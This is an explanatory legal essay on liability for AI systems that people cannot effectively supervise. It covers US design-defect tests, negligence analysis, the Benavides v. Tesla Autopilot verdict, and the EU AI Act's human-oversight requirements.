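
Only the gradual release fits within 40 hours, and it does the original job only if the firm can wait a day for each change. If five changes a week are urgent, the agent could release those at once, after a 30-minute review of each, and the other 95 gradually. The reviewers would then need about 34 hours, and the firm would have all 100 changes on time. A court asking whether a safer design was available would have to make a similar comparison, using measured review times instead of invented ones.

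## When does American law call a hard-to-supervise design defective?

A patient whose cancer an AI system missed, or a pedestrian hit by a self-steering car, may want to sue the maker. The maker will often reply that a radiologist or driver should have been watching. If nobody could have watched well enough, the injured person can answer that the design was at fault.

In American law, a design defect is a fault in a product's plan, so every unit has it, whereas a manufacturing defect is a departure from the plan in a particular unit. Makers can also be liable for inadequate warnings. State courts make most of these rules, which differ between states, but many courts draw on the Restatements of Torts. These are summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. A Restatement has no legal force in a state unless its courts adopt it.

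### Two tests of a design

The consumer expectations test comes from section 402A of the Second Restatement (1965). Under its comment i, a product is unreasonably dangerous if it is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer with common knowledge would expect (reprinted in InDret's *Defectiveness distinguished from dangerousness*). Good whiskey passes the test because everyone knows it makes people drunk, but whiskey with a poisonous amount of fusel oil fails.

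Under the risk-utility test, a court weighs the dangers of a design against its benefits. Open Casebook's *Products Liability* traces this test to negligence law, and the consumer expectations test to warranty law. Section 2(b) of the Third Restatement (1998) applies the risk-utility test by comparing designs. The claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk of harm, and that leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe".

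Twerski and Henderson (2009), in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs*, describe an Illinois case that illustrates the comparison. A drunk driver ran into the back of James Mikolajczyk's Ford Escort at high speed. Mikolajczyk died of head injuries, and his widow blamed the driver's seat, which had thrown him backwards. The defendants produced evidence that a seat that gives way protects people better overall, across different kinds of collision and people of different sizes. A design change that helps an overseer would also have to be judged across the full range of situations and users. For example, an alarm that wakes a dozing driver once a month may sound so often for alert drivers that they learn to ignore it.

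The Illinois Supreme Court declined to make every claimant prove an alternative design, but ruled that once either side offers evidence of risks and benefits, the jury should treat consumer expectations as one factor among many. Twerski and Henderson conclude that the consumer expectations test has practically no force left in Illinois. They count 25 states whose courts clearly support the alternative-design rule, and say that claimants elsewhere rarely, if ever, get an ordinary design case to a jury without evidence of an alternative.

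They drafted the rule for the Institute, so they are not neutral. But Clune (2024), in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*, also reports that about half the states have abandoned or restricted the consumer expectations test.

### Is AI software a product?

Product liability covers products, which the Third Restatement defines mainly as tangible goods. Tschider (2024) writes in *Humans Outside the Loop* that courts have traditionally treated software as a service, which leaves injured people with ordinary negligence claims. Software that runs a car or a drug pump is easier to treat as part of a product. Some courts have gone further, including a federal court in California that was willing in 2023 to apply product liability to social media sites. Tschider still considered it unsettled whether software is a product.

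Scholars also disagree about how well the existing categories fit. Tschider points out that designing and manufacturing an AI system are largely the same process, so courts may put the same fault in different categories. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks that AI mostly resembles traditional products and that the law needs only small adjustments. He would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, for which makers are liable even if they took every care. A claimant would then not need to show an alternative design. This might help a patient whose type of scan was missing from the training data, but not if the system works as its maker planned and is simply too hard to check.

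### When there is no better design to point to

A job is inherently hard to supervise, in the sense defined earlier, if no design that does it equally well would let the overseer catch enough errors in the time she has. If a claimant must offer an alternative design, she seems bound to lose a case over a system that does such a job, so makers would be least likely to be held liable for the systems that are hardest to oversee.

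A maker can still be liable when no alternative design would make supervision easier, because the alternative only has to reduce the risk of harm. For example, nobody can approve a fuel injection controller's actions one at a time, but a claimant could still show that a programmed limit would have prevented an engine fire. The alternative may also perform slightly worse than the original, because a court can decide that a large gain in safety justifies a small loss of performance.

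Even when a better design exists, the claimant may be unable to describe it. Tschider notes that a claimant needs enough information about the system to propose an alternative, and probably an expert witness, which adds time and expense. The maker has most of the information and may call it a trade secret. Some courts also require the alternative to be clearly different from the original in both design and function. Tschider proposes that judges relax the standard of evidence before trial so that claimants can reach discovery, when the maker must hand over documents.

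Claimants can sometimes avoid having to prove that a safer alternative design existed by showing that the product failed to do what it was plainly for. If a car's steering fails as the buyer leaves the dealership, Twerski and Henderson explain, a court can infer a defect from the accident. A court might do the same if a self-steering car drives into a wall in daylight. The inference is harder to draw about a system with a known error rate. If a maker says its scan reader misses 3 tumours in 100, a missed tumour doesn't show that anything is wrong with the design. Some courts are also wary of the inference. In a 2007 decision reprinted in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, the Texas Supreme Court wrote that a product's failure is not generally enough to prove a defect, and that a design claim requires proof of a safer alternative.

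### Narrower use as the alternative

A claimant who can't describe a better system might propose the same system limited to fewer uses. John Villasenor's *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* (Brookings, 2019) illustrates negligence and failure to warn with hypothetical software that reads MRI scans well at high resolution but unreliably at low resolution. A claimant could also argue that the software should have refused low-resolution scans.

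Suppose hospitals run 100,000 scans a year through the software, 5,000 of them at low resolution. It misreads 4 per cent of those and 0.2 per cent of the others, making 200 errors on the low-resolution scans and 190 on the rest. Refusing the low-resolution scans would prevent up to 200 of the 390 errors, while hospitals would lose the software's help with one scan in twenty. (Radiologists reading those scans alone would make some errors too, and the court would have to subtract them.)

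The maker would probably reply that the restricted software is a different product. Twerski and Henderson say that the alternative must belong to the same broad category as the original. Taking the alcohol out of whiskey would make it safer but useless to people who want an alcoholic drink. Similarly, a New York court refused in 2008 to accept "light" cigarettes as an alternative design for regular ones because smokers didn't treat them as a substitute.

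Restricted software that still reads 95 per cent of scans looks much more like a safer version of the same product. But if most buyers were rural clinics with old scanners, the same restriction could remove most of the product's value. So the court would have to find out what buyers use the product for, just as we have to describe a job before asking whether it is inherently hard to supervise.

The maker's own instructions may settle this. If the manual tells hospitals not to use low-resolution scans, the maker can hardly argue that a lock enforcing that rule would ruin the product. The same reasoning applies to a car whose manual restricts automatic steering to divided highways, and the claimants in *Benavides v. Tesla*, the subject of the next section, made a similar argument. This argument is probably the best answer to the puzzle in states that require an alternative design. It fails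 only when the system is hard to supervise in the conditions people buy it for.

### Products too dangerous to sell

A claimant could also argue that a system nobody can supervise should not be sold. Comment e to section 2 of the Third Restatement leaves open the possibility that courts might one day find a design so dangerous, and of so little use, that it is defective even though no safer version exists. The comment's example is an exploding novelty cigar.

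The New Jersey Supreme Court had gone further in *O'Brien v. Muskin* (1983). A man dived into an above-ground pool, his hands slid apart on the vinyl lining, and he hit his head on the bottom. The court held that a jury could find that the pool's dangers outweighed its benefits even if no safer lining was available. New Jersey's legislature restricted such claims in 1987. The Third Restatement later listed above-ground pools, along with alcohol and firearms, among the common products that are defective only if a claimant proves a specific fault in their manufacture, design or warnings.

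Courts have been reluctant to condemn whole categories of product because they think legislatures should make such decisions. Twerski and Henderson explain that they added comment e under pressure from critics, hoping to contain the idea of category-wide liability by acknowledging it. They report that no court relied on the comment to hold a maker liable in the next ten years. In 2006, for example, the Iowa Supreme Court refused to apply it to trampolines.

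Comment e is therefore a poor basis for a claim against most AI systems. A scan reader or a coding agent has obvious uses, however hard its errors are to catch. The claim would be stronger against a product with little benefit and a serious risk, such as a toy robot that moves unpredictably and is strong enough to break a small child's fingers.

### States that require no alternative

In some states, claimants don't have to offer a safer alternative design. William Aubin inhaled asbestos dust while supervising building work in Florida in the 1970s and later developed a fatal cancer. A jury found Union Carbide, which had supplied the asbestos, partly liable, and the trial court awarded him about $6.6 million. An appeals court reversed the judgment, partly because the trial court had not applied the Third Restatement's alternative-design rule. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide Corp* (2015), the Florida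 Supreme Court reinstated the judgment, holding that the consumer expectations test better serves the purposes of strict liability. The choice of test mattered a great deal because it is hard to say what a safer version of nearly pure asbestos would have been.

Under this test, the jury decides whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, so a maker can't win just by proving that nobody could have built a system that was easier to supervise. But a maker can lower those expectations, for example by showing drivers a notice on every trip that the car may steer into obstacles. Twerski and Henderson think a jury could find that an obvious danger doesn't violate consumers' expectations, even if it causes a terrible accident.

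Marketing can have the opposite effect. The factors the Illinois court adopted include expectations created by how a maker portrays its product. Tschider points out that Tesla called a feature "Full Self-Driving" but told drivers in the manual to stay ready to act at all times. A jury would have to decide whether the name or the manual shaped an ordinary driver's expectations.

The Florida rule may give patients little help in cases involving medical AI. Faegre Drinker's law firm note *Florida Appellate Court Authorizes the Use of the Risk-Utility Test* (2020) describes a Florida appeals court's refusal to apply *Aubin* to a device that removes blood during surgery. A patient encounters such a device only as part of an operation and has no real expectations about it. The court added that if the test applied at all, the relevant expectations would be the surgeon's. A radiologist knows far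 more than a patient about how scan-reading software fails, so she is more likely to expect its failures.

A state's formal rule may also matter less than it seems. Connecticut's highest court rejected the requirement to prove an alternative design in 1997, but Twerski and Henderson found no reported Connecticut case in which a claimant reached the jury on an ordinary design claim without proving one.

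### Vaccines and warnings

An AI maker's best analogy is the vaccine. Comment k to section 402A covers "unavoidably unsafe" products, which can't be made safe for their intended use with present knowledge. A law text from Open Textbooks gives the example of rabies vaccine, which can have dreadful side effects but prevents a disease that is almost always fatal. The seller of such a product should not be liable for its danger if it gives a proper warning. *Danger Is My Business* (Ausness, 2014) observes that prescription drugs, vaccines and medical devices receive special treatment because of their high social value.

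In *Kearl v. Lederle Laboratories* (1985), a California appeals court held that if a judge finds after a hearing that a product is unavoidably dangerous, the claimant can challenge its design only by proving negligence. Three years later, the California Supreme Court ended this hearing for prescription drugs and protected all of them from strict liability for their design.

The maker of a scan reader could argue that its product is similar because it finds cancers that doctors would miss and its remaining errors are impossible to spot. But the defence depends on the danger being unavoidable, and with AI that is usually what the parties dispute. The maker would need evidence that no practicable change, including a restriction on use, would have made the errors rarer or easier to catch. A maker that has never tested a more restricted version has little basis for saying that none would work.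 Page, a law professor who studied the debate that preceded section 402A, also finds comment k ambiguous and of little help in deciding who should bear the risks common to every unit of a product.

The most useful rule for the claimant is in comment l to section 2 of the Third Restatement. A maker that can reasonably design a risk out of a product can't just warn people about it. The drafters recognised that some users will never see a warning and that others will be inattentive. Engineers follow a similar order of priorities. According to Visual Expert, a website on human error, they remove the hazard if possible, otherwise put a guard between it and the user, and warn only if neither is feasible. The website calls this a rule of thumb rather than a scientific principle.

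An instruction to supervise works much like a warning, because it leaves the danger in place and relies on the user to avoid it. So a carmaker that writes "watch the road at all times" in the manual does not thereby defeat a claim if the claimant shows that a camera and an automatic slowdown would have prevented the crash. But comment l only helps a claimant who can point to a feasible safer design. If no such design exists, the maker may only have to give a clear warning.

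### Suing the organisation that uses the system

An injured person can also sue the deployer, the hospital or company that used the system. The claim is about how the deployer organised the work, so she doesn't need to propose a different product. She might argue, for example, that a hospital was negligent to give a radiologist 15 seconds to check each result.

Judges and scholars often analyse negligence with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

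*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden (the cost of the precaution), *P* the probability of harm and *L* the size of the loss. Many precautions only reduce the probability, so the useful comparison is between the cost and the reduction in expected loss. Suppose a hospital faces a 10 per cent chance each year of a $50 million loss, an expected loss of $5 million. A precaution that costs $2 million a year would cut the chance to 4 per cent and the expected loss to $2 million. It saves $3 million and costs $2 million, so omitting it is negligent.

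| Precaution | Yearly cost | Chance of loss afterwards | Expected loss avoided | Negligent to omit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic limits on the system | $2 million | 4% | $3 million | Yes |
| The same protection at twice the price | $4 million | 4% | $3 million | No |
| A reviewer who rarely notices errors | $2 million | 8% | $1 million | No |

The second row shows why the precaution's cost should be compared with the reduction in expected loss. The precaution costs $4 million, which is less than the $5 million expected loss, but it would reduce that loss by only $3 million. The third row suggests that naming an overseer isn't always reasonable care. If automation bias makes the reviewer miss most errors, she costs more than the losses she prevents, and the hospital should buy the automatic limits instead.

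The alternative-design rule uses the same reasoning, except that the precaution has to be a change to the product. Twerski and Henderson say they tried to put the essence of Hand's formula into section 2(b) without using the word "negligence", because many courts were attached to the language of strict liability.

### Does the burden approach infinity?

Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, argues that the formula fails for some AI systems. A hospital might use a tool because it detects tumours from image patterns that no person can see. If a clinician must verify the tool's output, the burden "effectively approaches infinity" because she cannot see those patterns. A court might then conclude that the formula yields no result, or that the hospital was not negligent because no feasible precaution existed.

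This is right about looking at the image again, but a hospital can take other precautions. It could run the tool on 2,000 old scans of patients whose later diagnoses it knows. If the tool marks 100 spots where nobody can see a tumour, one per patient, and 90 of those patients turn out to have had cancer there, the hospital has learned that about nine in ten such marks are right.

Such a study can't show which of the next ten marks is wrong. To find out, the hospital could require a biopsy or another kind of scan before surgery. It could also switch the tool off for groups of patients on whom the study found it unreliable. Suppose these measures cost $600,000 a year and cut the chance of a $10 million loss from 10 to 3 per cent. They reduce the expected loss by $700,000, so the hospital should adopt them. The calculation should also include the biopsy's own risks.

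Htin's argument is stronger where no independent test exists, or where the result would come too late. Even then, the hospital can decide not to use the tool, and the burden of that precaution is the loss of the tool's benefit. If the tool saves twenty lives a year and its errors kill one patient, using it is probably reasonable even though nobody can check individual results, but if those numbers are reversed, the hospital is negligent to use it, however carefully the clinicians look.

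Htin doesn't think deployers should escape liability either. He wants courts to replace the vague burden of "oversight" with duties they can check. Deployers would have to train people on the system's failures and arrange the work to suit human attention, for instance by having a judge write down her reasons before seeing an algorithm's risk score. He would also treat the use of an opaque system in high-stakes work as a breach of duty unless the system shows its uncertainty and which data influenced its answer. This last proposal goes too far without evidence that the displays help. In the apartment-price experiment described earlier, people became worse at correcting a model's large mistakes when they could see how it worked.

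Htin proposes presuming a developer negligent when its system causes harm that nobody can explain. The developer could rebut this presumption by showing that it had followed a recognised standard, such as the risk management framework of NIST, the American standards agency. This would give companies a clear target, but a company can complete every required document and still sell a system whose errors nobody catches.

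His economic argument for involving developers is better. Following the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, he argues that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose a developer can add a reliable warning signal for $5 million, while 1,000 hospitals would each have to spend $20,000 on extra checks to achieve the same result. The hospitals would spend $20 million in total, so suing only them would leave the cheaper remedy unused.

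### Who absorbs the blame?

People may blame the overseer for an accident even if she had little chance of preventing it. Madeleine Clare Elish, an automation researcher, called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In her account, people wrongly attribute a machine's error to the nearest human, which hides the responsibility of the system's builders.

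Htin's example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver was streaming a television show. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. Htin sees the driver's inattention as the predictable result of asking a person to watch a largely reliable machine.

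Makers can also shift the blame in advance. Tschider describes how they use contracts and manuals to make users responsible for supervising the system, then treat any lapse as the cause of the accident. She wrote in 2024 that Tesla had defeated most lawsuits about its driver assistance in this way, though the verdict discussed in the next section went against it. She thinks courts should refuse to enforce contract terms that make people responsible for supervision they can't carry out. She also proposes legislation to move liability to the "humans outside the loop", the people who design, train and test the system.

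Villasenor reaches a similar result under existing law, arguing that makers can't credibly blame people who use an AI system in reasonably foreseeable ways. Decades of research on complacency make a driver's wandering attention easy to foresee. It is less clear that a maker should foresee someone climbing into the back seat while the car drives itself.

When both the maker and the overseer are at fault, the outcome depends on how the state divides responsibility. Suppose a driver suffers $10 million of harm in a crash, and a jury finds her 70 per cent responsible and the carmaker 30 per cent. In many states the carmaker would pay her $3 million. In others she would get nothing because she was more than half at fault. In the few states that keep contributory negligence, she would get nothing even if her share were 1 per cent. The jury's view of how well a person can supervise such a car may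 therefore decide whether she gets any money.

The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price have tried to make this judgement more precise. They define a human in the loop as someone involved in a particular decision made with an algorithm, and they distinguish the roles such people play. Htin uses their scheme to separate people who can improve a decision from those who only hold the position. A person whose job is to slow the system down needs the power to delay it, and one who is there for emergencies needs enough information to recognise them. A court could compare the role the deployer claims for the overseer with the time, information and authority the overseer actually had.

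In *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2023) propose a more definite rule for cars. The law would treat the automated system as a "Computer Driver" and hold it to the standard of an attentive, unimpaired human driver. For a period after the system handed control to a person, she could not be at fault as a matter of law. If that period were ten seconds and the car crashed six seconds after the handover, a jury could not reduce the driver's compensation because she reacted too slowly.

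This would avoid the alternative-design puzzle, because a claimant would only have to show that the car drove worse than a careful person would have, not how anyone could have built it better. The rule is easiest to apply when the car signals the driver to take over. It is harder to apply when the driver is meant to supervise all the time, because the car may give no signal before it makes a mistake, and a court would have to decide when the ten seconds began.

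## What was decided in Benavides v. Tesla?

In August 2025, a federal jury in Florida found Tesla partly responsible for a death that one of its customers caused by not watching the road. He was using Autopilot, a Level 2 system that combines cruise control with automatic steering. Tesla argued that the accident was entirely his fault. The family of the woman who died argued that Tesla could have designed the car in a way that would probably have kept him watching the road.

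### The crash

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S home from his office in Boca Raton, a trip of about 100 miles. He had Autopilot on as he approached a T-intersection on Card Sound Road, an undivided two-lane road in Key Largo. The cruise control kept to 45 miles an hour on this kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 while Autopilot continued to steer.

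McGee dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light, went straight through the intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it didn't brake or sound a warning. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 62 miles an hour and was about 46 metres from the Tahoe. It displayed a visual alert, but the driver was unlikely to see it because he was looking at the floor.

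Benavides's family and Angulo sued McGee and Tesla, and McGee settled. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla rarely faces a jury over crashes because such suits are often dismissed or settled.

### Autopilot on the wrong roads

Tesla asked the court to reject the claims without a trial. In her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida refused to dismiss the most important ones. At this stage, a judge views the evidence in the claimants' favour and asks only whether a reasonable jury could agree with them.

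She let three theories of design defect go to the jury. The first was that drivers could turn on Autopilot outside its operational design domain. In the owner's manual, Tesla told drivers to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, and not where there might be cyclists or pedestrians. Card Sound Road had cross traffic, pedestrians and no central divider, but Autopilot worked there.

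The plaintiffs had good evidence that Tesla could have prevented this. The car had data on its position and the type of road it was on, which is how the cruise control could apply the 45-mph limit. Tesla had also programmed Autopilot not to work with a door open or the driver's seatbelt unfastened. General Motors already restricted its Super Cruise system to suitable highways. In 2017, after investigating an earlier fatal Tesla crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had recommended that carmakers add such restrictions, though it couldn't require them.

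Tesla replied that, under industry guidance, the driver of a Level 2 car decides when to use each feature. It also argued that Super Cruise was a poor comparison because that system let drivers take their hands off the wheel and so needed stricter safeguards. Judge Bloom thought the jury could weigh that difference. She also noted that following industry standards is evidence of a sound design but doesn't prove it.

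### Twenty-three strikeouts

The second theory was that Tesla did too little to keep drivers attentive. The car checked for attention by measuring torque, the turning force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. If it detected too little, it gave a series of visual and audible warnings. After three warnings, a "strikeout" disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive. But a driver could cancel the strikeout by pulling over, putting the car in park and setting off again.

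McGee did this often. He had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, and took an average of two and a half minutes to get Autopilot back after each one. He used Autopilot for 84 to 91 per cent of his driving time and received a warning about every ten miles. On the day of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another.

Tesla pointed out that the car had detected McGee's hands on the wheel during the last 20 seconds, so a quicker warning about missing hands would have made no difference. That was a reasonable answer to a complaint about slow warnings, but it helped the plaintiffs' broader argument, because a working sensor had registered a hand on the wheel while the driver was looking for his phone. Mary Cummings, the plaintiffs' expert on autonomous systems, said a camera watching the driver's face would have noticed his inattention sooner.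 The NTSB had already called steering torque a poor substitute for measuring attention.

The plaintiffs' other expert, the forensic engineer Alan Moore, proposed a longer lockout. He argued that if each strikeout had disabled Autopilot for a week, McGee would have been steering for himself at the intersection and would probably have been watching the road. Tesla objected that week-long lockouts would have changed the timing of McGee's later strikeouts, so nobody could know whether a lockout would have been in force that day. Judge Bloom found this persuasive, but only as a reason for the jury to give Moore's opinion less weight.

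The objection is weaker than it appears. If an earlier ban had still been in effect, McGee could not have used Autopilot on that drive. If no ban had been in effect and he had behaved as he did, the strikeout earlier in the drive would have started one. Autopilot could have been on at the intersection only if the threat of a ban had changed his behaviour, and Moore expected that change to make him more careful.

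It is harder to know whether McGee would still have reached for the phone without Autopilot. The warnings worked only while Autopilot was on, so the car's records can't show whether he paid more attention without it. Cummings conceded that no study showed Autopilot users reaching for dropped objects more often than other drivers. Moore based his view of how bans affect drivers partly on undocumented conversations with Tesla owners, which Judge Bloom agreed were hardly an "empirical study".

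Tesla later introduced a similar week-long suspension. It also recalled cars with Autopilot after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, found that the system's controls didn't do enough to keep drivers attentive. NHTSA noted 20 more crashes after the recall, so the changes did not solve the problem completely. But without knowing how far the recalled cars had travelled, we can't tell whether they crashed less often.

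### Should the car have braked?

The plaintiffs' third theory was that a car that had detected the obstacles should have warned McGee or stopped. Tesla answered that it had designed the emergency braking for vehicles ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a parked one. Moore himself thought the Tahoe's angle, the lighting and the car's speed were among the likely reasons the system hadn't reacted.

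Neither expert could name another car that would have stopped. In a state that requires proof of a reasonable alternative design, this might have defeated the theory. But under Florida's consumer expectations test, the plaintiffs only had to show that an ordinary buyer would have expected the car to warn the driver or brake in time.

Judge Bloom also let the plaintiffs argue that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately, but she dismissed two other claims. The manufacturing defect claim failed because nothing suggested that McGee's car differed from Tesla's design. The plaintiffs had asked her to wait because experts haven't settled how to classify mistakes in AI software, but she replied that they still needed evidence, even though the technology was new and complex. She dismissed the negligent misrepresentation claim because the plaintiffs themselves had never relied on anything Tesla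 said about the car.

### Tesla's defence

Tesla had a strong case that McGee was to blame. He told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He later testified that he had known it was his job, not the car's, to react to stop signs, and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. He would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away, which gave him about 11 seconds at 62 miles an hour. He had also sped up from 45, which nearly doubled the energy of the impact because energy rises with the square of speed.

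The plaintiffs' experts conceded that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash, and that people run the same stop sign in cars without Autopilot. They also accepted that blocking Autopilot on that road wouldn't have stopped McGee from accelerating. Tesla argued that pressing the accelerator had overridden the cruise control's braking. An alert about this had appeared on the dashboard about a minute before the crash. The plaintiffs disputed how much of Autopilot the accelerator had disabled.

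Tesla had also warned McGee. Each time he turned on the automatic steering, a message reminded him to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. The manual contained pages of warnings about injury and death, but he never read it. Judge Bloom decided that a jury could still find the warnings inadequate. The on-screen messages gave instructions but didn't describe what might happen if a driver ignored them, and the manual was available only in electronic form, which Cummings considered hard to use.

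McGee accepted that he was responsible for the car, but he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and expected it to stop for a parked vehicle. Judge Bloom compared him to a captain who is responsible for a ship but expects his first mate to cope. A driver who believes this might know that he should watch the road and still see little danger in looking away for a few seconds.

The plaintiffs blamed such beliefs partly on Tesla's marketing. In a 2016 commercial, Tesla claimed that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Two days before the crash, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that monitoring the driver would not help much once a system was dramatically more reliable than a person. But there was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial, and he didn't think Musk's statements had influenced his purchase. The marketing is better evidence of what ordinary buyers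 expected than of why McGee looked down. WSHB, a law firm that wrote about the case from the defence's side, thinks the marketing made jurors angry at Tesla even though nobody disputed McGee's negligence.

### The verdict

The jury assigned McGee 67 per cent of the fault, according to the verdict form cited by the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group that supports Tesla's appeal. That leaves 33 per cent for Tesla, which has to pay about $43 million to compensate the plaintiffs and $200 million in punitive damages. If the $43 million is Tesla's 33 per cent share, the jury valued the whole harm at about $130 million.

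Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) infers that the jurors accepted the theories about roads and driver attention. It adds that if McGee had been the injured person suing Tesla, the same division of fault would have left him with nothing in most states. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who had done nothing wrong, so Tesla had to pay its share.

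In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, before Benavides, the jury found that Tesla was not to blame. The driver in that case was a plaintiff and had been drinking, as Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* recounts. Jurors in Benavides may have been more willing to hold Tesla responsible because someone outside the car died. But the drivers' behaviour also differed, so two trials can't show which difference mattered most.

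### The appeal

In February 2026 the trial court refused to overturn the verdict and left the full award in place, according to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea's report *Kαμπάνα σε Tesla* (2026). Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858). In November 2026 Tesla was still asking that court to throw out the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect, according to Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026).

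Business groups have made the broadest argument against the verdict. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other associations argue in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that ordinary buyers in 2019 would not have expected a car to restrict where Autopilot worked, watch them with a camera, or brake for hazards outside its lane. Florida law judges a design by what was known and possible when the product was made. The groups warn that makers will stop adding safety technology if adding one feature makes them liable for leaving out others. *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict* (Kang, 2026) reports a similar argument from a manufacturers' association, which says the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving.

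The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also says that no car in existence in 2019 would have prevented the crash, which is a good reply to the theory about braking. Its example of a safety trade-off concerns braking too. A car that reacts to objects outside its lane may brake for a danger that isn't there, and the car behind may hit it.

The argument is less convincing against limiting the roads where Autopilot works. Such a limit could have helped without stopping the car, because McGee would have had to drive it himself and might then have kept his eyes on the road. Drivers would have lost Autopilot only on roads where Tesla had already told them not to use it. The strongest objection to this theory is still that McGee might have looked down anyway.

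The plaintiffs told the appeals court that the jury had heard enough evidence to find that Autopilot's defects led to the crash and that McGee was misled about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). An appeals court usually upholds such findings if a reasonable jury could have made them, even if the judges would have decided differently.

To win punitive damages, the plaintiffs in *Benavides* needed clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which is much harder to show than a defect. The Washington Legal Foundation argues that punitive damages are unavailable when a manufacturer followed industry standards, took steps to reduce the risk, and was less to blame than someone else. It relies on *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case.

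The foundation also argues that $200 million in punitive damages is too much in any case, and that the Constitution limits them here to the amount of the compensation, about $43 million. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, about $130 million, according to ifeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news article. If the court only reduced or removed the punitive damages, the finding that Tesla was liable would stand.

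### If no change would have helped

The plaintiffs presented the jury with several feasible design changes. Tesla could already restrict Autopilot to certain roads, and it later adopted longer lockouts. So the jury didn't have to decide whether a maker should be liable when no change would make its system easier to supervise.

The braking theory came closest to raising that question, because the plaintiffs could take it to the jury without identifying a car that would have stopped. But they still argued that Tesla could have done better, since its car had already detected the obstacles. A maker whose system gave no sign of an error would be in a different position.

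McGee also needed no special skill or information to supervise the car at that intersection. He only had to look up. Cameras and lockouts are sensible remedies for a driver who isn't watching, but they wouldn't help a radiologist who examines a scan carefully and still can't tell that the software is wrong.

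## What do the European Union's rules demand?

European Union law covers products that are hard to oversee both before and after they cause harm. The AI Act requires makers to design certain AI systems so that people can oversee them. The revised Product Liability Directive lets people injured by a defective product claim compensation from its maker without proving carelessness. Both laws matter to patients whose radiologist can't check the software she uses.

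### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, applies only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if certain EU product safety laws cover it, or cover the product in which it serves as a safety component. It is also high-risk if its maker intends it for one of eight sensitive areas, such as the administration of justice or access to education. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that AI agents aren't necessarily high-risk. For example, an agent that edits a firm's billing software usually wouldn't be.

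According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, makers must design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from misuse the maker could reasonably foresee.

The Act calls the maker the "provider" and gives it different duties from the deployer. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables the overseer to:

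- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

The provider can build oversight measures into the system, such as a display of the system's confidence. The provider can also specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a second reading of doubtful scans.

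The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and choose overseers with enough competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system and suspend it if a risk to health, safety or rights appears. *Regulating AI Agents* considers these duties too weak because the Act doesn't clearly oblige deployers to put the provider's oversight measures into practice. How serious this gap is depends on the instructions. If they require two radiologists to read each scan, a hospital that assigns one is not following them. It is less clear that a general duty to follow instructions would make a company set up a team to monitor its agents.

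Providers may also know too little to do their own part. Many build their products on another company's general-purpose model, and the Act doesn't require that company to disclose enough about the model's behaviour to support close oversight.

The Act sets a minimum number of overseers only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law can waive this requirement for police and border control. A second reviewer helps little if both people mistake the same lookalike for a match.

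None of these duties apply yet. The EU postponed them in the AI Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the eight sensitive areas and from 2 August 2028 to those under product safety laws, according to the law firm Gernandt & Danielsson's newsletter, *G&D Monthly Digest September 2026* (2026). Diagnostic software that is high-risk because it is a medical device would probably have the later date.

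### What if nobody can oversee the system?

Article 14 doesn't state whether a provider may still sell a system after finding that no design would let a person catch its errors.

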